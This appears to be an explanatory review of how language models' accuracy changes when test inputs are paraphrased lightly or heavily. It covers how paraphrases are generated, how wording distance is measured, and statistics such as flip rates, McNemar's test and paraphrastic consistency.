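# Paraphrase robustness of language models: how much performance falls when inputs are heavily reworded, and why light paraphrases can understate the drop

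## What does it mean for a language model to be robust to paraphrase?

A language model is robust to paraphrase if it gives the same correct result when a user rewords a request. One person might type "Book a table for two at an Italian restaurant at 7 tonight." Another might make the same request in three chatty sentences that never mention a table. A robust model makes the same booking for both. Researchers usually measure robustness by rewording the items in an existing test and comparing the model's scores on the two versions.

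A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains how such a system can answer questions. Given a text from the user, called a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This produces answers because answers tend to follow questions in the model's training text. The output therefore depends on the exact words of the prompt, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that two prompts with the same meaning will produce the same answer. They often do, because the model also learns in training that words with similar uses, such as "difficult" and "hard" in the textbook's example, have similar meanings. Researchers have to measure how far this extends to whole sentences.

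Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items, each with an answer that counts as correct (the gold answer). MMLU, one of the best known, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and computer science. Every model gets the same single wording of each item, which makes scores easy to compare. But as Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, people phrase the same question differently depending on context, intent and what they already know.

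A benchmark item is one of many possible wordings of the same request. Users care about how often the model answers correctly across the wordings they actually use, but the benchmark tests only one. Exam writers and dataset builders choose that wording, and it could be easier or harder for a model than what users type. If it were instead drawn at random from real usage, the average score over thousands of items would be about right, even though the result on any single item might be luck.

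### The invariance requirement

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the model's output, and T for a rewording that leaves unchanged what x asks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, state the ideal as an equation:

f(x) = f(T(x))

Read literally, this is stricter than most users need. An assistant that confirms a booking for "7 pm" in one case and "19:00" in the other has done nothing wrong. A more practical version compares correctness. Let c(y) equal 1 if the output y agrees with the gold answer and 0 if it does not. The requirement is then

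c(f(T(x))) = c(f(x))

for every T that preserves the request. The gold answer is the same on both sides, because T has not changed the question. When the two sides differ, the item has flipped, and flips run in both directions: some rewordings turn a right answer wrong, and others rescue an answer that was wrong on the original.

A model that fails on every wording satisfies this equation, which is why the definition at the top requires the same *correct* result. The equation also counts a model as unchanged when it gives two different wrong answers, such as 12 to a sum and 15 to its paraphrase when the correct answer is 14. Models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Faghih and colleagues remove this randomness before they compare wordings, so that any difference must come from the wording.

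### One booking in four wordings

Much of the work on rewording concerns task-oriented dialogue systems, programs that help users with tasks such as reserving a hotel room or catching a train. Two terms from this field specify what makes two differently worded requests the same. The *intent* is the task the user wants done, and the *slots* are the details the system must extract to do it. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) lists seven slots for restaurants in MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of conversations between people: food, price, area, name, time, day and number of people.

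The intent of the dinner request is to book a restaurant, and the request fills four slots: food (Italian), people (2), time (19:00) and day (today). The price, area and name slots are empty. The table shows the original request alongside three other wordings.

| Version | Wording | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Book a table for two at an Italian restaurant at 7 tonight." | Intent and four slots, all explicit |
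| Light | "Reserve a table for two at an Italian restaurant for 7 tonight." | Nothing changes |
| Heavy | "There will be two of us this evening. We'd like Italian food, and seven o'clock would suit. Can you get us in somewhere?" | Same intent and slots, in new places and new words |
| Borderline | "My partner and I are craving pasta tonight." | The time is gone, and the booking is at most a hint |

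The light version replaces two of the original's twelve words and keeps the order. The heavy version keeps only "two" and "Italian". To handle it, a system has to combine "this evening" in one sentence with "seven o'clock" in the next, and to recognize "get us in somewhere" as a request for a reservation. It seems fair to count the heavy version as a paraphrase because the slot value is still 19:00, although "would suit" is less strict about the time than "at 7".

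The pasta sentence is harder to classify as a paraphrase. "My partner and I" gives the number of people, and pasta suggests Italian food, but the sentence leaves out the time and doesn't make clear that the user wants a booking. *The SPPD System for Schema Guided Dialogue State Tracking Challenge* (2020) gives "Find a restaurant" and "Book a table" as example intents from a single domain, and craving pasta fits the first at least as well as the second. On its own, then, the sentence does not preserve the request, and a sensible assistant would ask for clarification. It could count as a paraphrase if the user had just mentioned seven o'clock and a reservation. If a test builder includes it without that context and keeps the old gold answer, the assistant loses a point for not inferring details that the user never gave.

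Because a remark can depend on earlier ones, the system keeps a *dialogue state*, a running record of everything the user has asked for so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks for a cheaper restaurant and then adds "Thai food, somewhere downtown". The state then holds cheap, Thai and centre. The system has to record "downtown" as "centre", so keeping the state already requires some tolerance of rewording.

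The standard score for this task is joint goal accuracy, the share of dialogue turns at which the recorded state is entirely right. If B(t) is the true state after turn t, B′(t) the system's version, and n the number of turns, then

joint goal accuracy = (number of turns t with B′(t) = B(t)) / n

Joint goal accuracy counts a turn as wrong if any slot value is wrong. Slot accuracy scores each slot separately, and it tends to be high because most slots are empty most of the time. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives an example with 135 slots, in which a system correctly leaves 130 empty, fills three correctly and gets two wrong. Its slot accuracy is 133/135, or about 98.5%, but its joint goal accuracy for that turn is zero. On MultiWOZ, Wu and colleagues' system reached 96.92% slot accuracy but only 48.62% joint goal accuracy.

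A mistake on one turn can also lower the score on later turns. Suppose a user says "seven o'clock would suit" and the system records seven in the morning. The user then asks for somewhere central, and then for somewhere cheap. The system may process both requests perfectly and still score zero on all three turns, because the wrong hour is still in the state. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) found this pattern in all but 59 of the 642 dialogues it examined. Since one misunderstood phrase can count as an error on several turns, a ten-point drop in joint goal accuracy is not equivalent to a ten-point drop on unrelated questions.

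Tool-using assistants, language models that carry out requests by calling software functions, face a very similar problem to these earlier systems. The assistant must choose a function (the intent) and fill in its arguments (the slots). For example, it might choose a booking function and fill in the cuisine, party size, date and time. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces the connection back to the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has more than 20,000 conversations in 20 domains. In that dataset, the system receives the conversation and a plain-language description of each service's intents and slots, so that it can work with services it wasn't trained on.

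### Changes that are not paraphrases

Studies of robustness alter inputs in many ways, not all of which are paraphrases. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) separates paraphrase from deliberate misspelling and treats synonym replacement as an easier way to produce some paraphrases. The same distinction applies here. Changing "Book a table" to "Reserve a table" is a very light paraphrase, while "Boko a table" contains a typo, because the user has chosen the same words and mistyped one.

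Formatting changes, such as putting a question in capitals or numbering the answer options differently, are separate from paraphrase because they leave the wording alone. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and others in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. If a study changed layout and wording together, it would be unclear which had changed accuracy, so Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer options in their original order.

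Edits that alter the facts are the easiest to miss, because they can be tiny. Changing 7 to 8 in the dinner request alters one character and produces a different booking, whereas the heavy version above replaces nearly all the wording and keeps the booking the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes many such pairs. For example, asking whether it is unhealthy to eat *before* 10pm is different from asking whether it is unhealthy to eat *after* 10pm. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same, but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" do not. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) notes that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and for that reason it adds distracting sentences to the passages instead of using paraphrases.

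Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, turned this difficulty into a method. They divided edits into those that should not change a system's response and those that should. Replacing "She bought a bike" with "She purchased a bicycle", or "How old are you" with "What's your age", belongs to the Should-Not-Change group, and a system that stumbles on such edits is over-sensitive. Turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee", or "install" into "uninstall", belongs to the Should-Change group. A system that carries on as before is over-stable. (Their Should-Not-Change group is wider than paraphrase, since it also includes swapped neighboring words, dropped function words and grammatical errors.)

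A small drop under paraphrase shows robustness only if the model still responds to changes in meaning. Niu and Bansal tested DynoNet, a system in which two copies, each with a private database, converse until they find the one entry their databases share. The rewordings that troubled other systems had no effect on DynoNet, but neither did added negations and antonyms. After further tests, including one that replaced everything except the named entities with random words, Niu and Bansal concluded that the system ignored all language apart from those entities. A restaurant assistant built that way could handle a heavily reworded request by spotting "two", "Italian" and "seven", but it would also book a table for a user who wrote that the two of them could not face Italian food at seven.

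### From invariance tests to large studies

In an early study, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for meaning-preserving changes that altered a model's prediction, then generalized them into simple replacement rules that caused errors across many inputs. Two years later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues included the idea in CheckList, a general toolkit for testing language software. Its *invariance test* applies a change that should not affect the output and counts how often the output changes. The method comes from software engineering, and it is practical because testers don't need to know the right answer, only that it should stay the same. CheckList's invariance tests extend well beyond paraphrase. For example, one swaps Cuba for Canada in a tweet to an airline, which changes the facts but should not change the tweet's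 sentiment. Faghih and colleagues report that Gan and Ng (2019) found substantial losses on reworded reading-comprehension questions, and that Elazar and others (2021) found that language models often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently.

Searching for wordings that break a model shows that such wordings exist, but not how much accuracy an ordinary user loses. Two large recent studies come closer to measuring that loss. Lunardi and colleagues used a language model to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. The models had to write out answers instead of choosing from a list, and the paraphrases had to pass automatic checks for unchanged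 meaning. Average accuracy changed little in most cases, but many individual answers flipped. The newest models in that study, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from spring 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

The remaining questions are how much performance falls when inputs are heavily reworded, in dialogue and tool use as well as on question-answering tests, and whether light paraphrases understate the drop. Light paraphrases are easy to produce in bulk, for instance by back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back), but they may do little more than change "book a table" to "reserve a table". A model could pass thousands of such tests and still fail when a user asks whether it can get them in somewhere. Heavier rewording is more likely to lose part of the meaning, such as the time of the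 booking, so a larger drop might reflect faulty paraphrases as well as a fragile model.

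## How are rewordings made, and what makes one light or heavy?

A rewording is a paraphrase only if it means the same as the original, so a test builder has to decide what counts as "the same" before measuring how much the wording has changed. The textbook definition, "alternative expressions of the same meaning", doesn't settle the hard cases. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses a language model to check paraphrases, calls this definition too broad for automatic checking and adds requirements as strict as unchanged capitalization and final punctuation. Researchers use different criteria depending on what they are testing. Few users of a booking assistant, for example, would want paraphrases to keep the same final punctuation.

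### When do two wordings mean the same?

*Reluctant Paraphrase* treats the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and counts two sentences as paraphrases if one set contains the other. By this definition, "There was a girl standing in the corner" and "There was a girl in the corner" are paraphrases, although the second omits that she was standing. This seems too lenient for a robustness test, because the correct answer may depend on the omitted detail.

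The stricter version requires the two sets to be equal. Each sentence must then entail the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be true as well. This version is practical because a trained classifier can estimate entailment. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accept a rewording only if such a classifier scores entailment above 0.75 in both directions.

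Requests are hard to compare by truth, because a request such as "Book a table" is neither true nor false. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass me the salt." Only the second has the form of a request, but at dinner people use both to ask for the salt.

Dialogue researchers check whether a rewording keeps the meaning of an utterance by comparing *dialogue acts*. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) defines a dialogue act as a domain, an intent, and the slot names and values, and a paraphrase as a new utterance with the same act. This test misses any difference in meaning that the system's slots don't record. For example, "Find a vet for my chihuahua" and "Find a vet for my dog" have the same act if the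 system records only the species, but different acts if it also records the breed.

A reworded question in a question-answering benchmark must keep the same gold answer, but two questions can share an answer without being paraphrases. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" are both answered by "Paris", but they ask different things. So Faghih and colleagues also have language models judge whether the original and reworded questions ask the same thing and carry the same assumptions.

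For tool-using assistants, the natural criterion is whether the reworded request calls for the same actions as the original. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, varies the style of a request and checks whether the assistant still completes the required actions. This criterion can be much looser than the others. For example, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) lists "Is it raining in Tokyo?" as a paraphrase of "What is the weather in Tokyo?" Both call for a weather lookup for Tokyo, and a system with a single weather intent could give them the same dialogue act. But they fail the gold-answer test, because "no" is a complete answer to the first and a poor answer to the second. "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", which the paper classes among ambiguous or indirect requests, is even further from a plain weather request, because the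 assistant could sensibly either look up the weather or ask when the user is traveling.

The right criterion depends on what the test grades. The two Tokyo questions are interchangeable if it compares only function calls, but not if it grades the written reply, in which case answering them differently is not a mistake.

### Seven ways to make a paraphrase

The simplest method is synonym substitution. A program picks a word, looks up a synonym and swaps it in, usually leaving slot values alone. Word order and sentence structure don't change. The synonym may not fit the grammar. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with "I want to go to Cambridge", which becomes "I wishing to go to Cambridge".

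Syntactic rules instead keep most of the words and rearrange them. The program works out the sentence's grammatical structure and then applies a rule, such as turning active into passive or moving a phrase to the front. *Reluctant Paraphrase* includes the change from "the car which was flashing its headlights" to "the car flashing its headlights". A rule that moves the time to the front would turn the dinner request into "At 7 tonight, book a table for two at an Italian restaurant."

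In back-translation, a translation system chooses the new wording by translating a sentence into another language and back. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) shows "restart alarm for school" becoming "reboot the alarm for school" when translated through Spanish and "reboot school alarm" through Czech. Typically, a few content words and some small grammatical words change, but the sentence stays recognizably close to the original. Back-translation can also lose a distinction that the intermediate language doesn't make. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, point out that Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She went to the store" can come back as "He went to the store".

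Thompson and Post avoid the bridge by having a multilingual translation model "translate" English into English. Left to itself, the model mostly copies the input, so they penalize copying. In simplified form, the program looks for the output y with the highest value of

p(y | meaning of x) − α · S(x, y)

where x is the input, S measures how many word sequences the two sentences share, and α sets how hard the program pushes away from the original wording. Their example sentence ends "turnover, employment, warehousing and prices are recorded". At a low α, little changes except that "warehousing" becomes "storage". At a higher α, the sentence turns active: "it records developments in turnover, employment, storage and prices". Human raters found that meaning and grammar both got worse as α rose, so the extra distance had a price.

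Researchers now usually have a language model freely reword large benchmarks. Lunardi and colleagues told their model only to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. This instruction doesn't specify how much to reword, so the model may change little. *PTEB* (2025) tested text embeddings with model-written paraphrases, and those of short sentences relied heavily on synonyms.

More specific instructions help. Faghih and colleagues gave their model randomly chosen cues, such as reordering clauses, changing the sentence's opening, or compressing or expanding it. Another safeguard is to keep certain details fixed. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the object and the destination in a household instruction with placeholders that the model must reproduce exactly while it rewords the action. This protects the meaning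 but leaves untested whether an agent recognizes the same object under another name.

Generation from a dialogue act discards the original sentence. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to produce an utterance from an act alone. Given a train request with destination Cambridge and arrival 20:45, it can write "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45." A marker in the act indicates whether the user is raising the topic for the first time, in which case the utterance has to mention the train. The program then restores any slot value the model has garbled and throws out utterances with missing or extra information. Since the model never works from the old wording, nearly all of it except the slot values can change, and so can any meaning the act doesn't record, such as how firm the user is about the time.

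Rewriting an input in a particular style changes its tone and often the type of sentence. *Lost in the Request* uses indirect, formal and verbose versions, among others. An indirect dinner request might be "It would be lovely to have a table for two at an Italian restaurant at 7 tonight", which keeps every detail word for word but removes the command. Indirect rewriting is apparently hard to do well, because only 64 of 90 planned indirect versions passed on WorkBench, one of the study's benchmarks.

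People can also write paraphrases by hand. For a test with real users, Liu and colleagues asked speakers to phrase two differently worded requests for each of 120 combinations of dialogue acts, talking as they normally would. Because the speakers started from dialogue acts, they had no sentence to imitate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (2021), which examined Finnish paraphrases, shows how far human wordings can diverge. Of 14,878 pairs whose vocabulary differed, synonyms explained all of the difference in only 951, about 6%. That corpus deliberately collects dissimilar pairs, so the figure shows what is possible more than what is typical. Fully manual paraphrasing is costly, and Lunardi and colleagues ruled it out for benchmarks as large as theirs.

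### Typologies of change

A free rewrite may swap two words or rebuild the whole sentence, so the name of a method is a weak guide to how a particular sentence changed. Linguists have therefore classified the changes themselves. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (Wahle, Gipp and Ruas, 2023) uses a corpus that labels 26 types of change, grouped by whether they affect word forms, vocabulary, syntax, the organization of the text and so on. One sentence pair can have several labels.

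Of 16,813 labels, 38% are changes of vocabulary, 28% are additions or deletions, and 4% are changes of syntax. Active-to-passive and similar switches account for just 161 labels. The type closest to a heavy rewording is the "semantic-based" change, with 152 labels, under 1%. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as expressing the same content in words so different that the parts no longer match up one to one. Rewording "Book a table" as "Can you get us in somewhere?" is a change of this kind. A sample of paraphrases from such a corpus will therefore contain few heavy ones.

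A rewording can also fit a paraphrase type and still change what is being requested. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, used the 26 types to reword instructions for language models. One of their additions turns a request for a headline into a request for a "concise" headline, which is a new constraint.

There is also no agreed order of paraphrase types from light to heavy. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) uses three levels, with synonyms as the lightest, structural rewording next, and back-translation as the heaviest. The alarm examples above suggest that back-translation could just as easily be the lightest.

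### Measuring the distance

Computing a number from the original and the reworded text avoids arguments about whether to call a rewording light or heavy. All but the last of the common measures below compare only the words, not their meaning.

- **Word change rate** = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the longer text
- **Overlap** = shared words / words in the shorter text
- **Jaccard distance** = 1 − (distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text)
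- **Position change** = the average, over shared words, of |position in text 1 − position in text 2| / length of the longer text
- **BLEU** = b × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the paraphrase that also occur in the original, and b lowers the score of a paraphrase shorter than the original
- **Embedding distance** = 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v are embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of each text

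Studies count edits in different ways, and this word change rate is only one of them. Faghih and colleagues use the overlap formula, and the position formula comes from Meng, Ao and colleagues (2021), in *ConRPG*. Their printed formula for Jaccard distance omits the "1 −", so it gives similarity instead. BLEU was designed to score translations, but Thompson and Post compute it between input and output, so a lower score means a more diverse paraphrase.

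The table shows the word-based measures for three versions of the dinner request: the light and heavy ones from the previous section and the reordered one above. The calculations ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Measure | Light ("Reserve a table…") | Reordered ("At 7 tonight, book…") | Heavy ("There will be two of us…") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word change rate | 2/12 = 0.17 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 22/23 = 0.96 |
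| Overlap | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Jaccard distance | 1 − 10/12 = 0.17 | 1 − 11/11 = 0 | 1 − 2/31 = 0.94 |
| Position change | 0 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |

The original has twelve words, eleven of them distinct because "at" occurs twice. The light version shares ten distinct words with it, all in the same positions. The heavy version has 23 words, 22 of them distinct, and shares two with the original. "Two" moves from fifth place to fourth and "Italian" from eighth to eleventh, so the position change is (1 + 3) / (2 × 23), or 0.09. For a repeated word, the calculation uses the first occurrence in the original and the nearest occurrence in the paraphrase.

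Overlap, Jaccard distance and word change rate all separate the light version from the heavy one. Faghih and colleagues discard candidates with an overlap above 0.8 as near-copies. Their filter would remove the light version and also the reordered version, which has a new structure but perfect overlap with the original. The reordered version also has a higher BLEU score than the light one, because moving one phrase leaves most word sequences intact.

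Position change detects the reordering but wrongly gives the heavy version a lower value than the reordered one, because the only two words left to compare happen to be near their old places. When the sentences share no words, as in Wahle's pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", the formula divides by zero. BLEU also handles heavy rewording poorly. It drops to zero when no four-word sequence survives, so it gives the heavy paraphrase the same score as an unrelated sentence.

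Word-based measures also don't distinguish changes that alter the meaning from those that preserve it. Meng and colleagues compare "I spent 5 dollars on this mug" with "I spent 6 dollars on this mug". The overlap is 6/7, the same as if "5" had become "five". In the heavy dinner request, "seven" also counts as a new word, although the time is the same.

Embedding distance has the reverse problem. A good embedding puts texts with the same meaning close together, so a successful heavy rewording may be as close to the original as a light one. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Embedding similarity correlated with a language model's verdicts on whether the meaning was the same (rank correlation 0.57). Edit distance, which counts changes to the surface text, correlated with them less strongly (−0.37). Tran calls edit distance and the verdicts nearly independent,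 which seems too strong given that correlation, and the pairs came from only six input texts. Still, the result supports using embeddings to check meaning and something else to measure rewording.

A test builder who wants heavy paraphrases therefore needs to measure at least how much the vocabulary and word order change, and to check separately that the meaning stays the same. These measures have no agreed cut-offs, but methods can differ widely. On MultiWOZ, Liu and colleagues found that word-level edits changed 16.0% of words, while generation from dialogue acts changed 74.4%.

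### A shared catalog

Two studies can use the same name for different edits, such as "typos", which is Tran's example. *perturber*, a free software library from IBM Research, is an attempt to standardize the definitions. It contains 68 named alterations in 11 families, each with a stated scope and settings, and applies one at a time so that researchers can isolate its effect. Most of the alterations involve spelling, spacing, quotation marks, look-alike characters or the order of fields in structured data, and are not paraphrases in the sense used here. Synonym replacement is in a family of word-level edits.

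The paraphrasing family has nine members, including changes of vocabulary or syntax, shifts of register (formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike), wordier phrasing, free paraphrase, and back-translation with a choice of bridge language. They closely match the methods above, except that none starts from a dialogue act.

For typos and spacing, the library works as a standard because the same text, settings and random seed always give the same output. Its paraphrases may differ each time because a language model writes them. The name of a paraphrase type also doesn't determine how heavily the text is reworded. In Tran's example of a free paraphrase, the quick brown fox that jumps becomes a swift brown fox that leaps, which is as light as changing "book" to "reserve". To make paraphrase results comparable, researchers still need to publish the sentences themselves, as Faghih and colleagues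 do, along with their measured distance from the originals.

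## How is the drop measured, and what does average accuracy hide?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in its original wording and in one paraphrase. It gets 80 of the originals right. When the questions are paraphrased, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but answers 9 of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, although the result changed on 19 questions.

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
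|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Several measures come from this table.

- **Absolute drop** = original accuracy − paraphrase accuracy = 80% − 79% = 1 point
- **Relative drop** = absolute drop / original accuracy = 1/80 = 1.25%
- **Flip rate given a correct original** = losses / correct originals = 10/80 = 12.5%
- **Recovery rate** = recoveries / wrong originals = 9/20 = 45%
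- **Mismatch rate** = (losses + recoveries) / all questions = 19/100 = 19%

The absolute drop depends on losses (right answers that become wrong) minus recoveries (wrong answers that become right). The mismatch rate depends on their sum, so many of a model's answers can change between right and wrong while its score stays the same. The relative drop helps to compare models with different starting accuracies. A fall from 90% to 85% and a fall from 10% to 5% are both five points, but the second removes half of the correct answers.

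For a user, the flip rate is probably the most worrying number, since the model fails one in eight of the questions it originally got right when they are reworded. But the model will have got some of the 80 originals right by luck, which doesn't carry over to a new wording, so a study would find some losses even if the paraphrases were no harder than the originals. Reporting recoveries as well therefore helps.

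### Is the drop more than chance?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a difference between two scores on the same questions could be chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for comparing a language model with a compressed version of itself, and it works equally well for two wordings. The test uses only the questions that flipped. If the paraphrases are no harder on average, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a recovery, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c recoveries, the test statistic is

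(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example this is 1/19, or about 0.05, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact version of the test uses the odds for 19 tosses of a fair coin, which give 10 or more heads half the time. The one-point drop is therefore no evidence that the paraphrases were harder.

The same drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers flip between right and wrong. If rewording had no effect on average accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a recovery, like a coin toss. On 1,000 questions, 10 losses and no recoveries make a one-point drop, and the probability of ten heads in ten tosses is about 0.001. A hundred losses and 90 recoveries make the same drop, but 190 tosses produce at least 100 heads about 26% of the time. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two scores as if they came from different questions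 overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is 50% and 10% of items flip.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but five paraphrases of one hard question may all fail for the same reason. A study with several paraphrases of each question should include only one per question in the test or use a version of the test for clustered data.

McNemar's test checks only for a change in average accuracy, so a model can pass it while flipping on a fifth of the questions. But some flips have nothing to do with wording. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing only the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. They had turned off random sampling, so the flips came from tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic.

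A model's answers can vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 answered the same 200 questions four times. It got 118 of them (59%) right in some runs and wrong in others, although the standard deviation of its overall score was only 4.1 points. If a study had reworded the questions between runs, it could have mistaken this variation for sensitivity to paraphrase. A mismatch rate between original and reworded questions therefore needs a baseline, which researchers can get by rerunning the original wording.

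### Several wordings of each question

A single paraphrase may happen to be easy or hard, so many studies use several. The main measures below use k wordings of each question, including the original.

- **Average accuracy** = the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings
- **Strict accuracy** = the share of questions the model gets right in all k wordings
- **Any-wording accuracy** = the share it gets right in at least one wording
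- **Conflicting sets** = the share of questions with at least two different results among their wordings
- **Majority mismatch** = the share of questions on which the original's result differs from the most common result across wordings
- **Worst-wording accuracy** = the lowest of k scores, when the first wordings of all questions form one version of the test, the second wordings another, and so on

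If every answer is either right or wrong, the share of conflicting sets equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its consistency score on the standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings. With one answer per wording, that deviation is zero when the three results agree and about 0.47 when they don't, so its average is about 0.47 times the share of conflicting sets.

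Worst-wording accuracy is never lower than strict accuracy and can be much higher. Suppose a model fails ten questions in each of three versions of a 100-question test, and never the same question twice. Its worst-wording accuracy is 90% because it scores 90% on every version, but its strict accuracy is 70% because it answers only 70 questions correctly in all three. The worst version is most informative when its wordings have something in common, such as a formal style.

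Strict accuracy has a serious drawback, which is that it depends on how many wordings the researchers wrote. An extra wording can turn a fully correct set into a conflicting one, but it can never do the reverse. Let θ be the probability that the model gets a particular question right in a randomly chosen wording. If the wordings are independent draws, then, averaging over questions,

strict accuracy = E[θᵏ]

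any-wording accuracy = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᵏ]

Strict accuracy falls as k grows and any-wording accuracy rises, unless every θ is 0 or 1. A model with θ = 0.95 on every question has a strict accuracy of 60% with ten wordings, while a weaker model with θ = 0.90 has 73% with three, so comparing the two scores would make the weaker model look better. Any-wording accuracy can overstate a model's ability, since blind guessing among four options, independently on each of five wordings, finds the right answer at least once on 76% of questions.

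Lunardi and colleagues observed the same effect in real data. The share of questions their models answered consistently fell steadily with each of the five paraphrases they added, and reversing the order made almost no difference. To compare strict accuracy across studies, researchers would have to cut every set down to the same number of wordings.

### Splitting the variance

A better-behaved measure comes from asking how much of the variation in correctness is due to the questions and how much to their wording. Let Y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, for a random question in a random wording. For each question, θ = E[Y | item], and overall accuracy A is the average of θ. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), so

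Var(Y) = A(1 − A) = A − A²

Var(E[Y | item]) = Var(θ) = E[θ²] − A²

E[Var(Y | item)] = E[θ(1 − θ)] = A − E[θ²]

Adding the last two lines cancels E[θ²] and leaves the first:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | item]) + E[Var(Y | item)]

The first term on the right is item difficulty, the variation between questions that are easy and hard for this model. The second is the variation between wordings of the same question.

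Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, turn the second term into a metric called paraphrastic consistency, or P_C. It is the probability that two random wordings of the same question are both right or both wrong:

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 · E[θ(1 − θ)]

So P_C is one minus twice the wording term. The table shows three imaginary models, each with 80% accuracy over ten wordings per question.

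| Pattern of results | Item term | Wording term | P_C | Strict | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions always right, 20% always wrong | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% always right, 40% right in five wordings | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 60% | 100% |
| Every question right in eight wordings | 0 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0% | 100% |

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these models. The first answers a question correctly in every wording or in none. The third can answer every question, but fails on one wording in five.

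P_C compares wordings two at a time, so adding more wordings to a study doesn't by itself lower it. Each pair must contain two different wordings, because with eight wordings, also pairing each one with itself would make the disagreement look an eighth too small. P_C does depend on accuracy A, because it can't go below 1 − 2A(1 − A). That floor is 0.50 for a model with 50% accuracy and about 0.90 for a model with 95%, so a P_C of 0.90 is impressive for the first model but nearly the worst possible for the second.

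The wording term also includes any randomness in the model's answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to newer models with a single run per wording, and therefore treats this term as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### The ParaNLU study

Srikanth and colleagues estimated P_C on ParaNLU, a dataset they built from 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the model reads the beginning and end of a story and picks the more plausible middle. In the other, it decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, learning that the ball falls in the gutter makes that conclusion less likely.

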